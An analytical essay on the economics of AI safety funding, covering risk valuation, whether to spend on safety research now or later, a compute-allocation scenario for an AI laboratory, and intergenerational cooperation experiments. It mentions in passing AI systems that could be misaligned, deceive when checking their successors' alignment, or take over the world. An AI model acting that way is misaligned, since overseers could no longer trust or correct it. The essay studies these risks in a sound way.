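Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger, but people can't pay a hundred times as much to avoid it, because they would run out of money. Almost nobody could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar is more painful to give up. But extinction may be worse than the sum of many separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to the species,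 because an individual's children can live on. Values estimated from small risks could therefore be too high or too low for extinction risk.

People disagree even more about the probabilities. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction run from Yann LeCun's less than 0.01 percent to Eliezer Yudkowsky's more than 95 percent. A group of successful forecasters gave 0.38 percent. In a large survey, AI researchers gave median answers of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, but those answers covered the long run and included permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. In Jones's model with the full cost counted, spending is worthwhile only if the risk in the coming decade is above about 2.4 percent, so people who accept the same economics can still disagree about whether to spend.

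*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, when it might have reasons to help them. If so, the chance of extinction would be lower than the chance of misalignment, and the right safety budget would be smaller.

The returns to research are the hardest part to estimate. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for safety makes researchers learn 1.5 times as fast, and the benefits of safety spending in his scenarios depend on assumptions like this. One measure can also leave less risk for the next to remove. If two measures each halve the risk, the first cuts a 1 percent risk by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley use an example like this to argue that returns fall steeply once governments have paid for the best measures.

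This uncertainty weakens the case for a huge budget much more than the case for a moderate one. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, spending $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Spending one percent of a year's American output, about $280 billion, would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 2,300. That sum is also about 150 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and the field's largest funder already has trouble finding enough people to do the work.

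## The view that spending later can be better than spending now

A funder that can't find enough good researchers today could invest its money and hire more later. Future researchers may also have more money, better tools and a clearer idea of which dangers are real. Such a delay differs from procrastination, because a perfectly patient funder could choose to wait and still approve of the plan when the time came.

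### What later researchers will have

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, called the problem with acting early nearsightedness. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

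AI may also do much of the later research itself. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show how much safety research Claude can lead. But the trend is a strong reason to wait. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive by 2030, $1 million invested at 5 percent for four years will buy as much research as about $12 million does today.

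The gains so far are smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic puts into use, but that the company doesn't believe its research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code is now the slowest step. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. Even instant coding would only halve the time.

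Checking results may be an especially slow step in safety research. A laboratory that asks an AI system how to align its successor needs a way to tell whether the answer is right, because the system might be mistaken or misaligned. Research on checking AI's work therefore has to come before the laboratory relies on AI for other safety research.

### Patient philanthropy

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, has developed the case for giving later. His paper *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) considers how a donor should divide money between current projects and investments when other donors to the same cause are less patient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that in many circumstances patient donors should invest everything for a long time before spending anything.

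Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient donor and an impatient donor each have $10 million for safety research, and the impatient donor will spend it all this year. Each extra dollar spent in a period adds less benefit than the one before, so let the benefit in each period be the square root of the millions spent. If the patient donor also spends everything this year, the total benefit is √20, or about 4.5. If the patient donor instead invests the $10 million at 5 percent for 20 years and then spends it, it grows to $26.5 million and the total benefit is √10 + √26.5, or about 8.3. In this example, the patient donor does best by spending nothing this year and investing the full amount.

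However, the money may come too late. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to* raises the possibility that humanity will destroy itself before the donor gives anything, or that future people will be so rich that they don't need the gift. In AI safety, powerful AI may also arrive and go well before the money is spent, leaving little for safety research to do.

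In the example, the patient donor should still invest everything unless the chance of being too late is above 39 percent. The best plan is to give $2 million now and invest the rest if that chance is 50 percent, and to give about $8.1 million now if it is 80 percent.

More generally, waiting a year is better for a small amount of money if

$$(1+r)(1-h)(1+g) > 1$$

where $r$ is the return on investments, $h$ is the chance that the opportunity disappears during the year, and $g$ is the growth in what a dollar achieves while the opportunity lasts. A 5 percent return and a 5 percent chance of being too late almost exactly cancel, which leaves the decision to $g$.

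Research assistance from AI could make $g$ very large. A tenfold rise in productivity over four years is 78 percent a year, enough to justify waiting even if $h$ were 30 percent. But $g$ measures the value of the next dollar, and other funders will have the same AI. If they use it to solve the easiest problems first, a dollar spent in 2030 will go toward harder ones. Rapid growth in safety budgets lowers $g$ for the same reason.

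In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now and letting them invest it at 7 percent. After a century they would have about $8.7 trillion, as much as if a foundation had invested it for them. If they would rather spend the money, they presumably gain more by doing so. This is a good objection to delaying cash gifts, but a weaker one to delaying safety research, since people in 2126 can't choose when their benefactors spend.

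### Growth and the time spent in danger

A richer society may also be willing to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can therefore make humanity safer in the long run, even if it raises the risk at first.

Their argument starts with state risk, the danger of remaining at a certain level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a period in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year. If the passage takes 40 years, the total risk is about 18 percent, but at twice the speed it is less than 10 percent. Stopping halfway would be worse than either, because the annual risk would continue forever. If $\delta(A)$ is the annual risk at technology level $A$ and $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress, the accumulated risk is

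$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

so greater speed reduces the risk taken at every level. This helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner spends nothing on safety, and risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, another dollar of consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of output and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

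In their simulation, the annual risk is 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving all of this risk, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The planner spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks. This result supports waiting less strongly than it appears to, because it depends on the model's assumption about the first dollar of safety spending. If early measures were cheap and very effective, the planner would start at once.

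Survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The simulation assumes that each doubling of consumption adds about 29 percent less wellbeing than the one before. If each doubling added at least as much as the last, the planner would never give up enough consumption, and catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

Faster progress can be harmful if safety doesn't keep up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. With illustrative numbers, humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival if technology grows with the square root of time, and no chance if it grows with time to the power 1.5. AI safety could resemble this example if it depends on training people, which takes years however fast AI improves.

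Faster growth can also be dangerous in itself. Transition risk is the danger of developing a new technology, as opposed to having it. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But faster growth raises transition risk if the annual danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a passage from the 2025 version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the annual danger, humanity spends half as long in danger but faces twice the total risk.

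The careful planner may be the least realistic part of the model. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that the model also assumes humans remain in charge. An AI system with fixed goals might underestimate the danger of growth.

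Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the newer version that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress. It applies much less to AI companies racing ahead while everything else moves at its usual speed, because the original result requires every technology that affects risk to accelerate together.

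### Different work at different times

In response to nearsightedness, Ord recommended starting early on finding out which problems matter, improving people's skills and organizations, and recruiting. He thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought direct research on particular dangers could mostly wait, unless it needed a long series of steps that had to happen in order.

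This advice depended on how far away the danger was. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and he recommended about a decade of preparation before shifting the emphasis to direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so his argument for delaying direct work on AI now supports doing it.

Direct research can also lead to more research. Ord accepted that some early studies would be needed to establish whether a risk was real and to make the subject respectable among academics. A reader replied in 2014 that doing research attracts researchers, while talking about it attracts people who like to talk about research. Olah's study of single neurons fits this reply well. Applied strictly, the nearsightedness argument implies that he should have waited for better tools, but his team's findings gave later researchers a reason to build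 them.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for when AI might arrive.

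Such long projects include completing a PhD, training students and founding a new field. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found AI governance, a field Ord hadn't heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Delay is especially harmful when the people trained would train others. Suppose a field has 10 supervisors, each of whom can train two new ones every five years. If they start in 2026, the field will have 30 supervisors in 2031 and 90 in 2036. If they wait until 2031 to start, it will have only 30 in 2036. A rich funder could hire physicists or programmers from other fields in 2036, but the new hires would still need time to learn the subject and somebody to teach them.

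### When a laboratory should use its computing power

Gan's scenario poses the same choice over 18 months instead of decades. It begins when AI can automate programming and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. The laboratory gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, and initially gives 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. For comparison, Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026.

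The danger from AI comes partly from each month spent at a given capability and partly from each increase in capability. A regulator wants to reduce this danger without delaying AI progress, so all the extra computing power for safety comes from what would otherwise serve customers, within the 11.5 percent limit on lost services. The table shows how much the timing of this extra safety work matters.

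| Share of computing power given to safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% early, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% in steps | 51% |

The last three schedules cost customers the same, so starting early reduces the risk by almost 7 percentage points at no extra cost. Early spending is also worthwhile in a less dangerous case that Gan considers, where the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 percent and the best schedule in the table lowers it to 14 percent.

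Early safety work protects more of the dangerous period. Customers also lose less when the laboratory moves a given percentage of its computing power from them to safety work early on, because it has less computing power then and its models are not yet very useful.

The case for starting early weakens if AI makes safety research much more productive. In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power but do not speed up safety research. Someone who expects AI to do most safety research could reasonably reject this assumption. Gan finds that a threefold rise in safety productivity would still not justify shifting computing power from early safety work to later safety work. A rise of more than 3.16-fold could justify the shift, but it might not be enough because early knowledge would still protect more of the period.

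The baseline also favors early work by assuming that progress in safety depends on the share of computing power it receives. Researchers therefore learn as much from 10 percent of a small laboratory's computing power as from 10 percent of a large one's. If the amount mattered as well, later research would benefit from more chips, and the advantage of starting early would shrink.

Taking computing power from capability research instead would slow AI progress and give safety researchers more time, but it would also prolong exposure to any danger that already existed. Because computing power is growing, halving capability research's share would postpone the end of the period by only about four months. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), adds that a laboratory that starts late can follow the usual schedule with a smaller share of its computing power and use the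 rest to improve safety.

Taking computing power from capability research may be cheaper than taking it from customers. In the model, this is true once capability research uses more than 64 percent of the total. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the share that went to research could be lower.

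### What later money can't buy

Funders can safely delay a project if, with unlimited money, they could still finish it between the first clear warning and the date when people need the results. Whether they could depends on what limits the project's speed.

| Work | What limits its speed | Could a funder buy it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model for known dangers | Computing power and staff | Yes, and the model has to exist first |
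| Fixing a flaw in one particular design | Knowing which design companies will use | Yes, and early work may be wasted |
| Running many similar experiments | Computing power and AI assistance | Yes, probably at a lower price |
| Training research supervisors | Years of practice and existing supervisors | Only partly, by hiring from other fields |
| Learning how to check research done by AI | Trial and error before relying on it | Not after the laboratory already relies on it |
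| Following how AI changes an institution over ten years | The calendar | No |

Money can speed up work that many people or machines can do at the same time. If a set of experiments would take one researcher ten years, a hundred researchers might finish it in a few weeks. But if each experiment takes six months and depends on the result of the one before, ten of them will take five years on any budget. AI could shorten the time between experiments, and in computer simulations it could shorten the experiments too. But if a study needs ten years of records from a hospital that adopts an AI system this year, AI can't shorten the wait.

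Some of this work costs little to begin. A funder could pay now to record how hospitals, courts or laboratories change as they rely more on AI, and leave most of the analysis to cheaper and better researchers later. If nobody starts until 2036, a ten-year record won't exist until 2046, and nobody will have observed how those institutions worked before they came to depend on AI.

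## Do people leave a shared resource for the next group? Laboratory evidence

If people neglect later generations because they gain nothing by helping them, they should use up any resource that only strangers will inherit. Experimenters can test this by paying one group to decide how much of a resource to take, then giving what is left to a new group.

### The Intergenerational Goods Game

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game, and several later experiments use versions of it. Each generation consists of five players who share a pool of 100 units. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units, worth 5 cents each. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. If they take more, the pool does not refill and every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an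 80 percent chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

A selfish player takes all 20 units, because nobody's pay depends on what others in the same generation take. Taking 10 instead costs the player 50 cents and benefits only people the player will never meet. If every generation takes 50 units, the expected total across all generations is 250 units, compared with 100 if the first generation takes everything.

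When players chose freely, 68 percent cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer. But of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only 4 were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth.

One real group took 5, 10, 10, 10 and 20 units. The first four players took 35 between them, which was 5 less than their fair share. The fifth took 10 too many, which brought the total to 55 and emptied the pool for good. Most groups contain someone like this. If 68 percent of people cooperate and groups form at random, the chance that all five members cooperate is only

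$$0.68^5 \approx 0.15$$

A few more pools survive because some players take very little, which makes up for someone else's greed.

### Letting the median vote decide

In another version, each of the five players proposed an amount, and each then received the median proposal, the third-highest. This rule helps if most players are willing to hold back, because three cooperators can overrule two players who propose 20. It wouldn't help a group of selfish players, who would all propose 20. One group proposed 7, 10, 10, 10 and 20. Those amounts add up to 57, but the median was 10, so the group took 50 and the pool refilled. All 20 pools in this version lasted until their games ended.

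People also asked for less when they voted. About 88 percent of voters proposed 10 units or fewer, while 68 percent of people who chose freely took that little. Hauser and colleagues think voting reassures conditional cooperators, people who will contribute if others do. A player who chooses freely may give up 50 cents and still lose the pool, whereas under the vote nobody in the group can take more than anyone else.

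The change in behavior matters more the longer the game lasts. If 68 percent of players cooperate, cooperators are the majority in 81 percent of random groups of five. The voting rule alone would therefore sustain most pools for one generation, but only about 4 percent for 15 generations. If 88 percent cooperate, they are the majority in 99 percent of groups, and about 81 percent of pools would last 15 generations. Hauser and colleagues found a similar figure, 84 percent, when they simulated 10,000 pools from the real players' choices.

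The table covers all seven versions of the experiment. Its last column gives the share of all generations that both received a full pool and passed it on, so a pool that collapsed early counts as a failure in every later generation.

| Rule | Chance of another generation | Most the group can safely take | Generations that passed on a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 80% | 50 | 6% |
| Vote binds all five | 80% | 50 | 100% |
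| Vote binds all five | 70% | 50 | 94% |
| Vote binds all five | 60% | 50 | 89% |
| Vote binds all five | 80% | 40 | 81% |
| Vote binds all five | 80% | 30 | 71% |
| Vote binds three of the five | 80% | 50 | 32% |

Voting still worked fairly well when the safe limit was 30 units. At that limit, a fair share was only 6 units, so a cooperator gave up 70 cents of a possible dollar.

Voting failed when it bound only three players and the other two chose their own amounts. In one such group, the three voters proposed 4, 10 and 10, so each received the median, 10. The other two took 20 and 6, bringing the total to 56 and exhausting the pool. The vote had raised one player's share from 4 to 10 without limiting the player who took 20. If all five had taken the amounts they named, the total would have been exactly 50, which was within the limit.

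Partial voting looked much better at first, since 70 percent of pools survived the first generation. But in the simulations only 1.5 percent lasted 15 generations, which means roughly a quarter of the remaining pools collapsed in each generation. An arrangement like this can look successful to the people who set it up and still fail a few generations later.

Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They also find that, across 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies. This only weakly supports the laboratory result, because it is a correlation and their measure of sustainability includes how affordable and secure a country's energy is.

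### When players don't know the limit

People who want to protect the future often don't know how much restraint is enough. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units. They told some players the exact limit and others only that it was between 30 and 50. In all, 415 people made decisions, some by free choice and some by median vote. The table shows how many of the generations that received a full pool left it full for the next.

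| Rule | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Median vote | 28 of 32 (88%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |

Voting made a large difference whether or not players knew the limit. Uncertainty about the limit made no clear difference, but this experiment could easily have missed one. It had only 25 free-choice groups, and most of them emptied the pool anyway, so uncertainty could not have made their results much worse. In simulations that reshuffled the players into new groups, uncertainty lowered the share of generations that refilled the pool from 90 to 78 percent with voting, and from 19 to 8 percent without it.

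Balmford and colleagues also applied the median rule to the choices of people who had not voted, to isolate the rule's effect. When the limit was known, the share of refills rose from 19 to 33 percent, compared with 90 percent for actual voters. When the limit was uncertain, it rose from 8 to 56 percent, compared with 78 percent for actual voters. Voting itself therefore seems to change behavior here too. The exact percentages are unreliable, however, because few free-choice pools reached a second generation. The simulations of later generations therefore draw on only 10 people for the known limit and 15 for the uncertain one.

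Players also guessed what others in their group would do, and those who expected others to take less took less themselves. This pattern would appear if people were conditional cooperators, but also if greedy people assumed everyone was like them.

### One decision-maker against three

A player in these games who takes too much might not care about the next group, or might care but expect the other players to empty the pool anyway. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by removing the other players.

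The experiment involved 260 visitors to public science events in Montpellier, France. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took 30 or fewer, for up to five generations. In one version, a generation was a single person who could take up to 60 units. In the other, it was three people who could each take up to 20 and couldn't talk to one another. Units were worth three times as much in the three-person version, so a player in either version could earn at most €9 and gave up €4.50 by taking only a fair share (30 units alone, or 10 in a group of three).

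Each player decided how much they would take in the first generation, in a middle generation and in the last. A random draw then determined which decision counted. The table shows how many players took no more than a fair share.

| Generation | One decision-maker | Three decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.8% | 69.9% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Last, with no successors | 65% | 63% |

People who decided alone almost always left the pool full. In simulations based on these choices, their pools lasted an average of 4.7 of the five generations, compared with 2.2 for groups of three.

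The last row shows that about 65 percent of people in both versions held back even when nobody would use the pool after them. Some players must have disliked emptying the pool even without successors, or misunderstood the game, so the 98 percent in the first row overstates how many people held back for the sake of their successors. Having successors raised restraint by about 33 percentage points among people who decided alone, but by only 7 points among first-generation players in groups of three.

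Most of the gap arose because people behaved differently in groups, and little of it because a group of three is more likely to include a greedy member. If three people each held back as often as the lone players did, all three would do so 94 percent of the time. In the simulations, only 52 percent of first generations in the three-person version left a full pool.

This is odd because a sacrifice can help more people in the three-person version. A lone player gives up €4.50 so that one person in the next generation can have €4.50. A member of a trio gives up the same amount and, if the other two do the same, helps three people get €4.50 each.

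Bayle and colleagues explain the result with a model that combines concern for successors with trust in contemporaries. Let $\beta$ be the weight a player puts on the next generation's welfare, $p$ the player's belief that the pool will survive if he or she holds back, and $z$ the most the player can take without emptying it, given what the others are likely to take. Holding back is worthwhile if

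$$\beta p \ge \frac{20 - z}{50 - z}$$

If the other two take their fair shares, $z$ is 10 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so a player with a $\beta$ of 0.6 holds back if $p$ is at least 0.42. If the others are likely to take 25 units between them, $z$ falls to 5 and the same player holds back only if $p$ is at least 0.56. A lone player doesn't have to trust anyone in the same generation, so only $\beta$ matters, and it has to be at least 0.5. A person with a $\beta$ of 0.6 would therefore always protect the pool when playing alone but might empty it when playing in a group.

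The model fits the results, but Bayle and colleagues didn't ask players what they expected the others to do. Some players may have been pessimistic about the rest. Some may have told themselves that someone else would save the pool, an excuse that a lone player doesn't have.

The sample is also unusual. Some of the events had an environmental theme, 100 of the players were minors, and some visitors were reluctant to accept payment at all. This probably made players more restrained in both versions. A more serious problem is that everyone at the final event played the three-person version, and they made up half of its players. If those visitors were greedier than the rest, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of playing with others. But the gap is 28 percentage points, so such a difference is unlikely to explain all of it. The gap was about as large among players over 14.

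The experiment counts against the simplest version of the view that each generation neglects its successors because it gets nothing in return. Selfish generations like those in Rangel's basic model would have emptied the pool whether they had one member or three. The results give more support to the view that conflict among the living is the main obstacle, although the conflict here is unusual. Someone who free rides on safety spending enjoys protection that others paid for, but in this game nobody gains from a contemporary's restraint. The players failed to cooperate for the benefit of later groups. Barro's families have a similar problem, since they love their descendants but leave the cost of research to one another.

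### Rewards for other people, decades later

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, tested whether groups would pay for a delayed benefit. Six players each received €40 and could contribute to a climate fund. If the group raised €120, each member earned another €45. If it raised less, they would probably lose that €45. Some groups would get the money the next day and others after seven weeks. In a third set of groups, the experimenters would spend the €45 on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate for decades but give the players nothing.

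*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) reports that about 70 percent of groups reached the target when the reward came the next day. None of the 11 groups whose reward was spent on planting trees reached it, and the best of them raised €116. Delaying the reward by seven weeks had a weaker effect than spending it on trees.

Unlike the next-day reward, the benefit from the trees came later, went mostly to other people, and wasn't cash. Waiting seven weeks for the reward did less harm than replacing it with trees, so the loss of a personal reward probably mattered more than the delay. A fair share of €20 was a good investment when the reward was €45 the next day, but a donation when the reward was trees. Six people also had to trust one another to donate, so the failure could reflect the same lack of trust that Bayle and colleagues found in groups of three.

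The result is weak evidence for or against present bias, because present bias would reduce the value of a reward tomorrow and a reward in seven weeks about equally.

Jochem Marotzke, one of the experimenters, argued in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that the people who make the effort also need a short-term material benefit, such as exports of climate-friendly technology. Anthropic's plan to sell explanations of its models' decisions would give interpretability research such a benefit.

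Something other than money may also persuade people to cooperate. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people at an Australian university. Cooperation was again high when players got the reward the next day and low when it went to trees. In a third version, the reward still went to trees, but players read three short texts during the game, and cooperation recovered. One text was about death and what people leave behind, one about how powerless future people are, and one about the sacrifices of the generation that fought the Second World War. Every group in that version read all three, so we can't tell which one worked. Some players may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next annual budget decision.

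### The same players or a succession of new ones

A chief executive who stays for twenty years will see more of a research program's results than any of five who serve four years each in succession. *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2015) compared decision makers who stay with decision makers who are replaced, in an experiment with 162 participants.

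Players in groups of three each chose from 1 to 11 tokens per round. The tokens stood for polluting activity, which lowered everyone's earnings in later rounds. Choosing 7 earned a player the most in the current round. If all three chose 7 every time, each would earn 937 points in the first round, then 453, 308 and 265 in the next three. If they all chose 4 every time, each would earn 703 in every round. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another.

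| Players | Average tokens per group |
|---|---|
| Best choice for all rounds together | 12 |
| Same three people in every round | 13.6 |
| New people each round, whose pay includes their successors' earnings | 15.3 |
| New people each round, whose pay depends only on their own round | 18.0 |
| Best choice for selfish people who play one round | 21 |

Even players with no financial stake in the future held back somewhat. Their average of 18 tokens is a third of the way from the selfish choice to the best one.

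Giving people a stake in their successors' earnings seemed to help, but less than keeping the same people. The averages were 13.6 tokens for lasting groups and 15.3 for new people with a stake, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap is clearer in estimates of where the groups were heading as the rounds went on, which were 12.0 for lasting groups and 15.9 for new people with a stake. The same estimate for new people without a stake was 17.6, and its difference from 15.9 could be due to chance. The benefit of tying pay to later results is therefore less certain than the averages suggest.

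Sherstyuk and colleagues think newcomers find it harder to trust both their contemporaries and their successors. A player who holds back today and stays in the game can make sure the effort continues, while a newcomer has to hope that strangers will do the same. When new players had a stake in the future, in about half of the player positions most of the people who filled them chose more tokens than they expected others in their group to choose. Among lasting players, only 28 percent usually did so.

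Each group could also leave advice for the next. In one game where people earned money only from their own round, a player wrote, "never go beyond 5 to save your future generations". A player in the next group advised, "Get the most out of it NOW!" Later groups can therefore pick up bad habits as well as good ones from records of what their predecessors did.

### How much the games resemble AI safety

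Restraint in the original game cost only 50 cents, and people might behave worse if it cost a year's profit. In *Intragenerational inequality and intergenerational sustainability*, Nasu, Tawhidul and colleagues (2024) ran the free-choice version with 340 Japanese students and raised the stakes more than tenfold, so that a player who took 10 units instead of 20 gave up 1,000 yen. When all players started with equal amounts, only 1 of 19 first generations handed a full pool to a second, although chance ended some games before a second generation could play. The average player took 12.6 units, compared with 11.5 in the original. Players took more, about 14 units on average, when some started richer than others.

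Groups whose members choose freely thus fail to preserve the resource at both levels of stakes. The encouraging results for voting and lone decision-makers are less certain, because these experiments did not test either with larger sums. Someone who gives up €4.50 at a science festival might be less generous with a month's salary.

A bigger difference is that the pool refills by itself if people leave it alone, whereas safety research takes money and skill and may fail. One person who takes too much can ruin a pool, but a company that spends nothing on safety research doesn't destroy the research that others have paid for. One large donor can fund a program alone, so Coefficient Giving is in some ways closer to Bayle's lone player than to a member of a group.

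The pool is a better model of decisions about whether to release a dangerous AI system. One careless company could cause a catastrophe even if the others are careful, just as one player who takes 20 units can undo the restraint of the other four. The climate game is closer to research funding, because players contribute money toward a goal. But a group that raised €116 of the €120 did no better than one that raised nothing, while a research budget that falls 3 percent short still pays for most of the research.

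Players also knew a safe level to aim for. Balmford and colleagues list AI alignment among problems whose tipping points are often unclear, but even players who were unsure of the game's tipping point knew that taking 6 units each was safe. No funder knows how much alignment research would certainly be enough. Each new group in the game also learned immediately whether its predecessors had succeeded, while AI safety funders may not learn this for decades.

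The pool games can't test whether societies procrastinate or whether they would do better to spend later. Each player makes one decision and can't put it off, and no generation can save its units for wiser successors to invest.

The groups also had no rivals. Each pool belonged to a single line of groups, so a group that held back lost nothing to a more selfish group elsewhere. An AI company that gives computing power to safety research may lose customers to one that doesn't. A vote by its board, or by one country's parliament, would bind only some of the people who can build dangerous systems, much as the partial vote bound only three of the five players. The two unbound players earned nothing extra when the other three held back, but AI companies outside an agreement would gain customers, so a partial agreement could be even harder to sustain in the AI industry.

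## Experiments with punishment, binding rules and spokespeople for the future

A binding vote can keep a shared pool full, but someone has to enforce the result, and no authority can do that for every AI company and country. Researchers have therefore looked for tools that don't need such an authority. They have also tested ways for one generation to restrict the next, or to hear from someone who speaks for it.

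### Letting players fine one another

In 2017, 420 students at two German universities played a version of the Intergenerational Goods Game in which they gave money instead of limiting what they took. In each session, four groups of three took turns. Members of the first group received €10 each and could put any part of it into a group account. If together they put in at least €15, each member of the next group also received €10 and faced the same choice. If they put in less, every later group got nothing. Members of the fourth group made no decision and received €5 each if the third group had put in enough.

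This is closer to funding research than the original game, because players spend money they already have on something only their successors will use.

In 18 of the 35 sessions, players saw what the others in their group had given and could then pay €1 to take €3 from another member, up to twice per member. Players could fine only members of their own group, so people who received nothing because an earlier group gave too little could not punish that group. A selfish player would never pay for a fine, since fines come too late to change the contributions.

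| | Sessions | Second group received money | Third group | Fourth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 17 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fines | 18 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Fines had only a small effect on individuals. With fines, 79 percent of players gave at least €5, compared with 68 percent without, a gap that could be due to chance. But a group usually needs all three members to give that much. At these rates, three random players would all do so about 49 percent of the time with fines and 31 percent without, so a small rise in the share of people who give enough can lead to a larger rise in the share of groups that succeed.

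The evidence for fines is weaker than it looks in the table. In their most favorable test, the experimenters counted every group that never received money as a separate failure, so a session that collapsed at the start counted three times. Among groups that had a chance to pay, 18 of 33 reached the target with fines and 7 of 24 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time.

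The fines were also too small to deter a committed free rider, who kept an extra €5 by giving nothing. In groups that missed the target, fines cost the average member about €1.50, although people who gave less than the others lost more. Imposing fines also cost money, and average earnings were not clearly higher in the sessions that allowed them.

The players' motives are more encouraging. When a first group missed the target, 42 percent of its members paid to fine someone, and more than 90 percent of those who explained a fine mentioned fairness to later groups. So some people will spend money on behalf of successors they will never meet.

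AI companies could copy this arrangement without a central authority. For example, they might run a shared research program and exclude any laboratory that stops funding safety research. The German results suggest that such pressure helps when most members already want to contribute, so it would do little in an industry where most companies would rather not pay.

### Binding the next generation

People may also invest less because they expect their successors to waste what they leave. *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Perez, 2022) gives AI safety as an example of a problem that needs effort from successive governments, each of which is tempted to leave the work to the next.

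Bar-Ilan University's *Binding the Future* (2024) describes an experiment in which one generation could restrict the next. The 97 participants formed chains of five, with one person per generation. Each person could take all 100 units in the pool, which left nothing for anyone later, or take 50, which let the pool refill. In some chains, a person could also take 40 units and spend 10 on a rule that stopped the next person from emptying the pool. That person could then only take 50 or pay to renew the rule.

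The rule protects the person after next. The next person inherits a full pool anyway and loses an option. Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, call the willingness to pay for the rule "long-sighted altruism". In the first generation, 27 percent bought the rule, 38 percent took 50 units and 35 percent took everything. With the rule available, 48.5 percent of chains lasted until the fourth generation, compared with 24.8 percent without it.

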